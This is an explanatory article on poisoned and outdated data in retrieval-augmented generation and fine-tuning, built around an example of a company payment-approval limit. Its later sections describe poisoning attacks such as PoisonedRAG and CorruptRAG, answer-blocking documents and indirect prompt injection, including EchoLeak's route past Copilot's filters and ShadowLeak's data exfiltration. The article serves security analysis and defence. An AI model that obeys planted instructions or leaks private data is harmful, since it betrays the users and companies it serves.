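# Poisoned and outdated data in retrieval-augmented generation and fine-tuning: which risks are security issues and which are reliability issues

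## How company data reaches a language model, and where it can go wrong

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Its developers train it on a very large body of text, and it gains no new facts after that training ends. Most of a company's contracts, price lists and internal rules were never in that text, and it could not have included a rule that changed last week. Organisations that want answers about their own affairs therefore have to supply the data, mainly in two ways. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents relevant to a question and places them in the model's prompt, the text that the model processes before it replies. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

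With either retrieval or fine-tuning, the model's answers depend on data that somebody has to protect and keep up to date. Poisoning means deliberately placing or altering data so that a system that later uses it misbehaves. Stale data was correct when it was stored but no longer matches the current facts, rules or permissions. Users often can't tell which of the two caused a bad answer, although it seems natural to assign poisoning to a security team and stale data, which is usually unintentional, to whoever maintains the documents.

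Suppose a company has for years required a second approval for supplier payments above $10,000. Management lowers the limit to $2,000, and staff ask an assistant built on a language model what the limit is. If the assistant answers "$10,000", employees will pay invoices between the two figures, such as one for $6,000, with only one approval.

### From a document to an answer

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides a RAG system into an offline phase, which prepares documents before anyone asks a question, and an online phase, which runs once for each question.

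In the offline phase, connectors first copy files from shared drives, wikis, ticket systems and sometimes outside websites, and loaders reduce them to plain text. More people can change the data at this stage than at any other, because anyone who can save a file in a connected folder can add to what the assistant draws on, even if they have never heard of the assistant. *Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* (2025), published by OWASP, a non-profit that lists common software risks, names insiders, prompts, data seeding and unverified data providers as origins of bad data, whether accidental or malicious. Correcting the data at this stage takes an ordinary edit, such as the finance department saving a new policy. Someone has to remove the old file separately, and the pipeline runs normally even if nobody does.

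Good loaders also keep each file's timestamp and source address, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists authorship as worth keeping too. These details are used to establish provenance, a record of where data came from, who changed it and when. If the loader discards them, they are hard to reconstruct later from the text alone.

Next the system splits each document into passages, which it indexes and fetches as units. The regulatory-compliance system in *From Naive RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (2026) uses passages of 500 to 800 tokens (words or parts of words). Splitting by a fixed length is fast, but Tang, Li and colleagues point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) that it can cut a text in the middle of a thought. Suppose page one of the old payment policy carries the note "superseded" and page four carries the $10,000 figure. After splitting, the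 two are in different passages, so the system can fetch the figure without the warning.

An embedding model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, with similar meanings given similar numbers. The system saves the embeddings, the passages and their metadata in the retrieval store, the indexed collection it later fetches from. Because the store holds a copy of the text, an edit to the original file doesn't change the store until the system embeds the text again.

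Normally only the indexing job and the administrators can write to the store directly, though anyone who gets hold of their credentials can too. Read access is less straightforward, because an indexing job may run under an account that can open every file. The store then holds passages that many of the assistant's users could not open at the source. For this reason OWASP recommends stores that check permissions and keep the data of different user groups apart.

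*Carolina Guide* (2026) describes a carefully built assistant for university policies and traces how a correction reaches it. When an administrator publishes new text, the system raises the document's version number and queues a job. A background worker later splits the text, embeds the passages and writes them to the store. Each entry's identifier combines document, version and passage number, so new entries do not overwrite old ones, which is presumably one reason the design includes a nightly job to clear out residual entries. Until the update finishes, the official database and the store can differ. In this system the gap should last hours at most, but at a company where an indexing job fails unnoticed, it may last for months.

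The online phase begins when someone types a question. Some systems first decide whether to search at all, for example by having the model judge whether it already has the answer. Tang and colleagues note that models are poor at judging the limits of their own knowledge. When such a system skips the search, the finance department's update to the store has no effect on the answer.

If the system does search, a component called the retriever embeds the question and compares it with the stored passages. In the common "dense" form of retrieval, the score of a passage *d* for a question *q* is the inner product of their two embeddings:

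*s*(*q*, *d*) = *q*₁*d*₁ + *q*₂*d*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*d*ₙ

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three invented ones are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the question be (0.6, 0.7, 0.1), the old payment policy (0.7, 0.6, 0.2), the new policy (0.7, 0.6, 0.1) and the canteen menu (0.1, 0.1, 0.9). The scores are 0.86 for the old policy, 0.85 for the new one and 0.22 for the menu. The retriever correctly ranks both policies above the menu, which is unrelated to the question, but it wrongly puts the old policy first. The formula contains no term for a passage's date, author or truth, and two versions of a rule that differ in a single figure will tend to score almost the same.

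Many systems combine this score with a keyword search, which handles names and product codes better because it matches exact terms. A second model may then rerank the candidates. The sample code in *Agentic Large Language Models* retrieves 200 candidates from the index and passes on the top *k*, which is 8 by default. The compliance system passes far more to its model, typically 15,000 to 25,000 tokens, or between 19 and 50 passages given its passage size. A larger *k* increases the chance of including both the current rule and the old one. Nobody adds data at the ranking step, but whoever wrote a passage has already influenced its rank through their choice of words. A filter can apply corrections at this step, for example by dropping superseded passages, but only if someone has marked them as superseded.

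Finally, the system places the top passages in the prompt next to the question, and the model writes the answer. The user reads the answer, perhaps with links to the passages behind it. A user who spots an error can report it, but nothing changes until somebody traces the error to a document.

How closely the answer follows the store is something Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that introduced the term RAG, were able to measure. Their system searched 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each, and it used the retriever's scores as weights on the answer:

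*p*(*y* | *x*) ≈ Σ *p*(*z* | *x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*), summed over the top *k* passages *z*

Here *x* is the question and *y* is the answer. The first factor is the retriever's weight for a passage, and the second is the probability that the model writes *y* after reading it. Most current systems drop the explicit weights and put all the passages into one prompt. The team built one index from Wikipedia as of December 2016 and another as of December 2018, then asked about 82 positions whose holders had changed between those dates. With the matching index, the system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. Accuracy was 4% for the 2018 leaders with the 2016 index and 12% for the 2016 leaders with the 2018 index.

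Lewis and colleagues rightly present this as an advantage, since replacing the index updated the system with no further training. It is also a hazard, because whoever controls the store, or neglects it, largely determines the answer. The model in that experiment was small by today's standards, and a current model may resist a passage that contradicts its training, so the exact percentages are unlikely to carry over, but RAG is designed to make answers depend on the store.

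Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, observe that an attacker can target a retrieval-augmented system without touching the model or the user's visible prompt. They divide the route from source to answer into six stages, along which an attacker can plant content before retrieval, manipulate the search, exploit the model through the text it has fetched, or extract protected documents. PoisonedRAG, an attack that injects passages to change the answer to a known question, is an example of planting content.

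### From examples to a fine-tuned model

In fine-tuning, which has no search step, someone first chooses examples, usually pairs of a question and the desired answer, from sources such as help-desk records, policy manuals or earlier conversations with an assistant. Everyone who wrote that material in effect contributes to the dataset, as does any outside firm that supplies or labels data. The people who assemble the dataset can read all of it. Errors are still easy to correct at this point, because a wrong example is a line in a file that anyone with access can fix or delete.

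Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine what it writes. For examples with questions *x*ⱼ and desired answers *y*ⱼ, the usual procedure changes the weights θ in small steps to reduce

*L*(θ) = −Σⱼ log *p*(*y*ⱼ | *x*ⱼ; θ)

Training makes each recorded answer more probable. If thirty help-desk replies give the limit as $10,000, training makes "$10,000" more probable, even if the company chose those replies only for their polite tone. Like the retriever's score, the formula doesn't take into account when a text was written or who wrote it.

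After training, the payment limit can't be corrected by editing a single line, because the weights hold the combined influence of all the examples and no single weight stores the limit. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) explains that compressing knowledge into a model's parameters gives up direct writability, so revising a fact means retraining or rebuilding. Tang and colleagues point out that fine-tuning requires access to the weights, which the vendors of many models do not give, and that it degrades some of what the model could do before. For these reasons, they regard RAG as the default for company facts.

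Testing comes next, but it will catch a wrong limit only if someone has updated the test. If the answer key predates the change, "$10,000" counts as correct and "$2,000" as an error, so the outdated model passes and a corrected one fails. Anyone who can edit the answer key can therefore quietly influence what the company releases.

Once the model is released, every user can in principle draw on everything it absorbed. A retrieval store can check permissions for each passage, but this isn't possible with a model's weights because they aren't divided into passages. Making a later correction means fixing the training examples, retraining and retesting the model, and replacing every copy of the old one. If a technician then rolls the system back to an earlier version because of an unrelated fault, the old limit returns.

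### Four sources of one wrong answer

The assistant's "$10,000" can thus have different causes. A dishonest employee, or an outsider with access to a shared folder, may have planted a false policy note after the change. The genuine old policy may still be in a folder because nobody thought to remove it. Finance may have deleted the old policy from the drive while its passages stayed in the index. Or the company may have fine-tuned the model before the change. The user sees the same error in each case, and it may well be worded just as confidently.

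An administrator who has a log of the fetched passages can get further.

| Source of "$10,000" | What the administrator finds | What removes the error |
|---|---|---|
| A planted document | A passage with a live source file, and an author or date that doesn't fit the official policy | Deleting the file and its passages, then finding out who had write access and what else they added |
| An old document nobody removed | A passage with a live source file, a genuine author and an old date | Withdrawing the file and updating the index |
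| A deleted document still in the index | A passage whose source file no longer exists | Deleting the leftover passages and repairing the indexing job |
| A model fine-tuned before the change | No fetched passage with that figure | Retraining on corrected examples, or supplying the current rule through retrieval |

The first two rows differ only in provenance, and even the administrator may be unable to tell them apart if a forger backdates the note or a loader discards authors and dates. The last row is also ambiguous, because the model may have invented the wrong limit rather than remembered it, and the absence of a passage does not show which.

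### Security terms and reliability terms

Security specialists try to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. The U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions* defines these terms for American federal agencies. Confidentiality means "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure", so an assistant that shows the payroll file to an intern violates it. Availability means "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information", and it fails when somebody plants a text that makes the assistant refuse every question about payments. Integrity means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", and it includes authenticity. The planted policy note is an attack on integrity. The old policy is harder to classify because nobody has modified it since finance approved it.

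*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, uses an international standard's definition of reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval" under given conditions. NIST extends this to the system's entire lifetime. Accuracy, which contributes to reliability, is closeness to the true values or to those accepted as true. By these measures, all four versions of the wrong answer are failures, however they arose. The chapter treats security as a separate characteristic, lists data poisoning among the common security concerns, and says that a system can be secure but inaccurate.

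Xu and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey. They include a risk only if external knowledge carries a threat, opens a path for one or makes one materially worse. They exclude the RAGBench benchmark because it measures ordinary answer quality.

In practice, whether a fault goes to a security team depends on whether it counts as a vulnerability. NIST's glossary gives as its main definition a weakness in an information system, its security procedures, internal controls or implementation that "could be exploited or triggered by a ...". It also lists more than a dozen variants from other documents. Some mention only exploitation, while others also cover events that trigger the weakness by accident.

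The CVE Program runs the public catalogue of known security flaws. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, "causing a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". They also describe it as a set of conditions or behaviours that "allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". This second description matches the definition in *Vulnerability* by CERT/CC, a long-established centre for coordinating the disclosure of software flaws, which includes defects, configuration choices and environmental changes among the possible causes. For doubtful cases, the CVE rules add that conditions that lead to no security impact should not count as vulnerabilities. Their examples of security impact are greater access for an attacker, reduced availability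 of a target and any other violation of security policy. Specialists disagree on whether a forgotten $10,000 policy ever produces such an impact.

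## Planting false documents in a retrieval store

Few people would dispute that a planted document is a security problem, since someone puts it there to change an answer. It is less clear how much an attacker needs to succeed. The first experiments suggested that an attacker needs very little. Some later experiments found that attackers need more than that, and others found that they need even less.

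### How PoisonedRAG works

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) designed the attack that most later studies build on. The attacker picks a question and tries to make the system give a chosen false answer to anyone who asks it. In their example, the question is who runs OpenAI and the false answer is Tim Cook. At the company with the payment rule, a dishonest employee might pick the question of what the approval limit is and the answer "$10,000", so that a $6,000 invoice goes through with one signature.

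The attacker can add a few texts to the retrieval store but can't read what it already holds, and can't inspect or query the language model. In the black-box version of the attack, the attacker also knows nothing about the retriever. In the white-box version, the attacker has a copy of the retriever, which is realistic when a company uses a public one, such as the one that comes with NVIDIA's ChatRTX.

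For target questions *Q*₁ to *Q*ₘ with chosen answers *R*₁ to *R*ₘ, the attacker looks for the set *G* of planted texts that maximises

(1/*m*) · Σᵢ **1**[ LLM(*Q*ᵢ, top *k* passages for *Q*ᵢ from *D* ∪ *G*) = *R*ᵢ ]

*D* is the clean store, and the term in brackets is 1 when the system gives the attacker's chosen answer and 0 when it doesn't. The whole expression is the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions that get the chosen answer. An attacker who can't see *D* or the model can't calculate this rate, so Zou and colleagues replace it with two conditions that the attacker can work on for each text separately. The retrieval condition is that the text ranks among the top *k* for the question. The generation condition is that a model that reads only this text gives the chosen answer. The generation condition is a rule of thumb, because a text that works alone may fail next to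 passages that contradict it, but it has a better chance than a text that fails alone.

The attack joins two pieces of text, one to rank high in retrieval and one to carry the false claim, because a single piece can easily fail at one of these. A copy of the question would rank very high but contain no answer, and a fluent false statement may be worded too differently from the question to rank at all. In the black-box version, the ranking piece is the question itself, since nothing resembles the question more closely. In the white-box version, the attacker uses the retriever's parameters to adjust that piece until the embedding of the whole text is as close as possible to the question's. Unlike hiding instructions in a document, the attack does not need a command in either piece.

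Zou and colleagues also tested the pieces separately on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions. Texts containing only the question took every place in the prompt, but the attack succeeded only 3% of the time. Texts containing only the false claim took about half the places and succeeded 69% of the time. Texts containing both succeeded 97% of the time. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles, the false claim alone succeeded 100% of the time, so adding the question was unnecessary there.

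The main experiments used three stores, with 2,681,468 Wikipedia texts for Natural Questions, 5,233,329 Wikipedia texts for HotpotQA and 8,841,823 web texts for MS-MARCO. The team chose 100 questions from each set and planted five texts per question, and the retriever passed the five top-ranked texts to the model. With Google's PaLM 2 writing the answers, the black-box attack succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions, respectively. With seven other models, including GPT-4, it succeeded on between 88% and 98%. Giving the attacker a copy of the retriever helped little, and with PaLM 2 it slightly lowered the success rate on two of the three sets. Keeping the choice of retriever secret therefore gives a company little protection.

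The scoring program counted an attack as successful whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply. When the researchers read the replies themselves, the black-box success rate for GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

### Why five texts among millions suffice

Five texts make up about 0.0002% of the Natural Questions store, but that share doesn't affect the attack because the model receives only the top *k* passages. In the earlier worked example, the old payment policy ranked first with a score of 0.86. A forged note with the embedding (0.7, 0.7, 0.1) would score 0.92 against the same question and rank first instead. It would still rank first if the company added ten million more canteen menus. A bigger store protects an answer only if it contains more passages that score highly against the same question.

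Zou and colleagues confirmed this with a chatbot built on 21,015,324 passages from the December 2018 edition of Wikipedia, an index similar to the one Lewis and colleagues used. The black-box attack succeeded on 94% to 100% of the questions.

If *N* planted texts all rank above the genuine ones, *k* − *N* places remain for genuine passages, so with *k* = *N* = 5 there are none. Retrieving more passages, an obvious countermeasure, didn't fully stop the black-box attack. With *k* = 50, the five planted texts filled only a tenth of the prompt, yet the attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions. One likely reason is that most passages in a long prompt are on the same subject but don't contain the answer, which leaves only a few correct passages to counter the false ones.

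The team tried three other defences. Rewording the user's question before the search, so that it no longer matched the copy in the planted text, lowered the black-box attack's success rate from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. Screening for high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, couldn't catch planted texts without also flagging many genuine ones, because a language model had written the false claims and they read normally. Deleting exact duplicates changed nothing, since each planted text had different wording.

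Testing an assistant on a random sample of questions is also unlikely to expose the attack. Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted. In the black-box version of the attack, the system retrieved planted texts for 0.3% of these questions, and none of the answers changed.

### From five documents to one

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among the retrieved passages. They examined 50 Natural Questions queries in an unpoisoned system and found that most had fewer than three relevant texts in the top five, so five planted texts easily outnumber them. Planting five documents also carries a greater risk of discovery than planting one.

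CorruptRAG, an attack by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, plants a single false document. The correct passages will still be in the prompt, so the attacker gives the model a reason to disregard them by describing the correct answer as outdated and the false one as the latest information. The researchers attribute the attack's success to language models' tendency to trust recent information. A basic version, CorruptRAG-AS, follows a fixed template. In CorruptRAG-AK, a language model rewrites the template as ordinary prose, which can also mislead the system on related questions.

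This makes a forgery hard to tell from an honest correction. When management lowers the payment limit, finance publishes a notice that a new figure replaces the old one. A forger would write the same kind of notice with a different number. A model trained to discount such notices would resist CorruptRAG but would also miss real policy changes.

Other single-document attacks add different kinds of support for the false claim. AuthChain, introduced in *One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025), gives the document a chain of apparent evidence and signs of authority, and remains effective on questions that link several facts. In *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker invents events that explain why the accepted answer changed and names institutions that supposedly endorse the new one. Lu, Li and colleagues also compared attacks, limiting every method to one planted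 document per question. Success rates varied with the question set and model, from 22% to 46% for PoisonedRAG, 55% to 77% for CorruptRAG-AK, 53% to 83% for AuthChain and 61% to 91% for ToxicRAG.

These figures support the objection to PoisonedRAG, but they are weak evidence about large stores. Lu and colleagues indexed at most 127 genuine passages for Natural Questions and 200 for HotpotQA. In stores that small, at least one planted document reached the prompt for 99% or 100% of the questions in both sets, depending on the attack, so the experiment mostly measures how well a document competes once the model reads it. The four models were also small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and each figure comes from a single run.

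### Tests closer to working systems

Other researchers have reproduced the original result under similar conditions. In *Divide and Doubt*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt PoisonedRAG with a newer model writing the texts and used the full HotpotQA store. They counted an attack as successful only if the reply contained the false answer and omitted the correct one. Against an undefended system with five planted texts and *k* = 5, the black-box attack succeeded on 89% to 91% of 100 questions with three open-weight models. Filters that look for clusters of similar passages cut this to 2% or 3%, but more varied planted texts raised it again to between 20% and 39%.

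The early attack success rates fall when the test system resembles one that a company would run. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, point out that most earlier experiments indexed each planted text whole. In a working pipeline, the attacker doesn't know where the text will be split into passages. A split can separate a planted claim from the words meant to get it retrieved, just as it can separate the word "superseded" from an old payment limit. Hu and colleagues also found that slightly rewording the question can halve an attack's success, a larger loss than Zou and colleagues had measured. *DisarmRAG* (2025) also reports that earlier attacks fail under realistic configurations.

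This weakness came more from the early texts than from the method. Hu and colleagues trained a language model to write planted texts that survive splitting and rewording. Under realistic conditions, these texts were up to 1.68 times as effective at changing facts as earlier attacks.

The amount of correct material in the store matters even more. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran 13 attacks on standard question sets and on versions expanded with more texts containing the correct answers. On Natural Questions, the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG fell from 62% to 11% and that of CorruptRAG-AK from 88% to 50%. On HotpotQA, they fell from 81% to 20% and from 99% to 47%. The added texts push planted ones out of the top *k* and contradict those that remain.

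A public fact may appear on dozens of web pages, so an assistant that searches the web already has some of this protection. But a company's approval limit may appear in only one policy document. For private facts like this, the higher success rates from the sparser original stores are probably the better guide.

Rerankers also weaken the early attacks. Unlike a retriever, a reranker processes the question and the passage together, so it can detect when a copied question doesn't fit the text around it. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, trained one on ordinary questions and passages, with no examples of attacks. They also attached the question to every candidate passage, so a planted text containing it had no advantage. With five planted texts per question, PoisonedRAG fell from 72.6% to 34.8% on Natural Questions, CorruptRAG-AK from 85.0% to 27.2%, and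 the template-based CorruptRAG-AS from 85.8% to 3.0%.

Yang and colleagues then designed an attack for systems with rerankers. It uses more coherent passages and, where the attacker has a copy of the reranker, alters about 1% of the characters to raise the passages' scores. It succeeded on 72.2% of the questions with five planted texts and on 58.6% with one. Without a copy of the reranker, five texts still succeeded on 63.0%. The system was weak, answering only 37.4% of the questions correctly with the reranker and no attack, so a better model might resist more often. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) describes another attack, whose success rate fell by only 10.7 percentage points when a reranker was used. Adding keyword search to the reranker still left the success rate at 41.5%. A reranker is worth having, though it adds 100 to 200 milliseconds per question, but an attacker who expects one can regain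 much of the lost success rate.

### Systems that do more than one search

Most of these experiments used a system that searches once and answers once. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) compared four designs, all running on GPT-5-mini, with one planted document per question. The store was the full Natural Questions collection, and for each of the 921 questions an ordinary search found a correct passage in the top ten. The model therefore had to choose between conflicting passages, whereas in the original PoisonedRAG set-up the model often had only false ones.

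The plain design passes ten passages to the model. In the agentic design, the model can reword its query and search again. In the debate design, ten copies of the model each read one passage and argue, then another call to the model decides the answer. The recursive design gathers every passage from the articles that a broad search matches, typically about 2,600 passages, and the model writes code to sort and compare them.

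Korn planted either a CorruptRAG-AK passage or a plain false passage with nothing added to help it rank or to discredit other sources. The last two columns below cover only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack and for which it received the planted passage.

| Design | Correct answers with no attack | Misled by a plain false passage | Misled by CorruptRAG-AK |
|---|---|---|---|
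| Plain | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agentic | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The plain design's 81.9% is probably the most worrying figure here for anyone who hopes newer models will solve the problem. GPT-5-mini is a reasoning model, far more capable than those in the original study, and it had nine other passages to compare with the planted one. Many of the questions concern public facts that it may well have learned in training, but it would have no such knowledge of a company's private rules. Zhang, Xin and colleagues also found the leading models of their time vulnerable, although Korn notes that systems based on Anthropic's Claude were markedly more resistant in their tests. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

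The recursive design did best, but Korn can't tell whether this is because the model compared the evidence more carefully or because one false passage among 2,600 has little influence. Debate looks less promising than its score suggests, since Korn's version gave no definite answer to 41.4% of the questions even without an attack. Korn warns that the original debate system, built for other models, may do better.

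The three designs that fetch ten passages at a time retrieved the plain false passage, which has nothing to help it rank, for only about 61.5% of the questions. When the plain design did retrieve it, the passage changed nearly half of the correct answers. Korn uses this passage partly to represent innocent errors, such as an outdated policy, so the result suggests that a document can displace a correct one even if it wasn't designed as an attack.

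Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that attacks also succeed much less often in systems that let the model decide whether to search at all. But a model that skips the search will miss a corrected policy as well as a planted one.

### Documents that block an answer

An attacker may want the system to give no answer rather than a false one. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2025) showed in *Machine Against the RAG* that a single "blocker" document can make a system refuse a particular question, supposedly because it lacks the information or because an answer would be unsafe. They call this jamming. In security terms it is an attack on availability, since the correct policy remains unaltered in the store but staff can't get it through the assistant.

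Shafran and colleagues' new method improves the document step by step through trial and error. It needs no hidden instructions and no knowledge of which embedding model or language model the target uses. They also found that existing safety metrics for language models don't capture this weakness. That is unsurprising if those metrics reward caution, because a jammed system would score well on them.

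Zhang, Xin and colleagues included three jamming methods in their benchmark. These blocked between 59% and 87% of the targeted questions on the standard Natural Questions store, but between 1% and 5% on the expanded store. Jamming therefore seems to depend on a shortage of good passages even more than attacks that produce false answers do. The benchmark also covers attacks that try to block every question containing a chosen word or phrase. Their success rates on the standard store were 99%, 35% and 0%, and the most successful attack fell to 5% on the expanded store.

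A refusal is easier to notice than a wrong figure, and an employee who gets one can ask finance instead. The cause is harder to find, because a working system should also reply "I don't have that information" when a document is missing. The first person to investigate will probably look for a missing document rather than an extra one.

### What the attacker has to know

All the targeted attacks require the attacker to predict the question. For a company assistant this is often easy, since employees will ask about approval limits, bank details and holiday allowances. The exact wording is harder to guess, but the rewording tests suggest that an inexact guess weakens the attack without stopping it.

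CorruptRAG also requires the attacker to know the correct answer, because the planted document has to describe it as outdated. Zhang, Chen and colleagues consider this practical because the attacker can ask the system beforehand. That works for a public chatbot, or for an employee with access to an internal one. An outsider can't question an internal assistant, and can't look up an unpublished fact, such as a payment limit, elsewhere. The strongest single-document attacks therefore suit insiders, or outsiders who target facts that anyone can check.

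### Who can write to the store

Every attack in this section also requires a way to get text into the store. Zou and colleagues name edits to Wikipedia, fake news, malicious websites and insiders as possible routes, and cite an estimate that an attacker could edit at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Lu and colleagues explicitly leave open whether any particular deployment grants such access. That depends on which sources its connectors index. If an assistant indexes only policies that finance has approved, an outsider first has to take over an account or find a willing employee. If it also indexes support tickets, any customer can add text by filing one.

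*Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, examines Ask Astro, an open-source chatbot that answers technical questions about the products of Astronomer, a company whose software manages data-processing jobs. Ask Astro is also a reference design that other developers are likely to copy. Besides official documentation, it indexed public contributions from GitHub discussions, Stack Overflow questions and answers, and a registry of user-submitted components. It skipped Stack Overflow answers with a score of zero or less but otherwise gave these sources the same authority as the official documentation.

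Trail of Bits rated one finding as high severity. An attacker who knows when the system collects documents can use several fake accounts to post a whole discussion just before a run, then delete it just afterwards. Forum moderators see nothing, but the text stays in the store because Ask Astro had no process for removing deleted posts. The same fault can cause harm without an attacker, because the chatbot would also have kept using a wrong answer that a well-meaning user had posted and then deleted.

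A second weakness was that Ask Astro joined each GitHub discussion and its comments into one string, with authors and dates written into the text itself. A commenter could imitate that layout and forge an entire discussion, including messages that appeared to come from Astronomer's own staff. Under a rule to trust only official authors, the forged staff messages would have been trusted over genuine comments from other users. Trail of Bits rated the finding low severity, and the developers have since fixed it.

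Ask Astro already had a reranker and a further filter that removed irrelevant documents. Neither is designed to check whether a relevant document is true, and Trail of Bits argues that no automated method can do this without error. The firm recommends promptly updating the store when source documents are edited or deleted, but considers this insufficient because forum moderators have their own priorities and don't work for the company that runs the chatbot. It therefore also recommends that people at that company keep reviewing the store and record what they remove.

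## Documents that give the model instructions

A planted document can contain instructions for the model, such as an order to search the user's files for passwords, without stating anything false. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The injection is indirect because the attacker never types anything into the assistant and may not have an account.

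### False statements and commands

At the company with the payment rule, a forged note that gives the limit as $10,000 affects only answers about the limit, and it does damage only if an employee acts on one of those answers. A supplier could instead send an email containing instructions for the assistant to collect other suppliers' bank details and send them to an outside address. An employee might ask about delivery dates and get a correct answer while the assistant sends out the bank details.

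OWASP describes a simpler case, in which a job applicant adds white text on a white background to a résumé that tells the screening system to recommend them. A recruiter who opens the file sees an ordinary résumé, but the loader ignores colours and passes on all the text. When the recruiter asks the system about the applicant's qualifications, it recommends the applicant, who is unqualified. Checking the résumé's facts wouldn't reveal the hidden instruction, because they may all be true.

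Attackers who use instructions also have less to predict, because an instruction can work with any question that brings the document into the prompt, whereas a PoisonedRAG text is tied to one question. Xu and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 attack studies in their survey describe attacks that don't depend on a target the attacker knows beforehand, such as a particular question or record. Only 2 of the 56 defence studies deal mainly with such attacks.

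Some planted texts are hard to assign to either group. CorruptRAG describes the correct answer as outdated, which is a claim about the world, but it works by making the model disregard the other passages, much as an instruction to do so would. Xu and colleagues sort attacks by where the attacker first acts, so they count ConfusedPilot, which plants instructions in company documents, as poisoning of the store, alongside PoisonedRAG. This makes sense for prevention, because anyone who can save a false policy in a connected folder can also save an instruction there.

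### Why the model can't reliably tell data from instructions

A RAG system joins the developer's rules, the user's question and the fetched passages into one sequence of tokens. The model then predicts each new token *y*ₜ from everything before it:

*p*(*y*ₜ | rules, question, passages, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

The model processes the rules, the question and the passages in the same way. Developers can put markers around the passages and train the model to give less weight to instructions inside them. This helps, but the model learns only a tendency, which a well-worded passage may overcome. In *EchoLeak*, a study of a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, Reddy and Gujral (2025) recommend combining such markers with an instruction to treat the marked text as having no authority, but that instruction is also just text in the prompt.

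Databases had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a field meant for something else, such as a surname. Programmers can prevent it by sending the program's command and the user's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. Reddy and Gujral point out that free-form language can't go through such strict checks.

Removing every instruction from the passages wouldn't work either, because business documents are full of legitimate ones. The payment policy tells staff to get a second approval, and an employee may well ask the assistant to follow the steps in a manual. Whether an instruction is an attack depends on who wrote it and whether the user wants the assistant to follow it, and the wording may not show either of these.

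The researchers who found the Microsoft flaw made use of this. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that their email never mentioned an AI and read like a request to the person who received it, and that Microsoft's filter for injected instructions let it through. Ravia adds that such filters are hard to train because good collections of real injections are scarce.

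### What the assistant can reach

The harm an injected instruction can do depends on what the assistant can access. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents data theft. A chatbot that can access only public manuals has no private data to steal, and one that reads only text from trusted staff is unlikely to receive an attacker's instructions.

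An assistant that can't send email may still leak private data through a link or an image in its reply. Loading an image sends its web address to a server, and that address can contain the data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a more direct attack called ShadowLeak, demonstrated against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to Gmail and the web. Hidden text in an email made the agent find sensitive messages and visit a web address that included their contents. The researchers reported that this worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

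Willison's three conditions apply to theft, but an assistant that can act may do other damage. If the company lets its assistant approve invoices, an injected instruction could approve the $6,000 invoice directly, without misleading an employee about the limit. The résumé attack requires even less, since it involves no private data and sends nothing out.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, files, internal sites and Teams chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, which sells protection for AI systems, found that an outsider with no account at the victim's company could use Copilot to steal data by sending one email from any address.

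The researchers called the attack "zero-click" because the victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The victim did have to ask Copilot a question that caused it to fetch the email. Ravia's team didn't know how Copilot's retriever worked, so they wrote a long email covering many workplace topics, assuming that some part would match whatever the victim asked.

Once the email was in the prompt, its instructions led Copilot to put the most sensitive information it could find into its reply, in a form that the employee's software automatically sent to the attacker. The attack had to get past the injection filter, a filter that removed outside links, and a list of approved web domains. The email also stopped Copilot from naming it as a source, so the employee would at most have noticed a broken image.

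According to Ravia, anything in the model's context could leak, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched from the employee's mail and files. Such a leak would be serious, but it wouldn't include everything the company stores. Copilot could fetch only what the employee had permission to open, and the attacker couldn't choose when the employee would ask a question or what it would be about.

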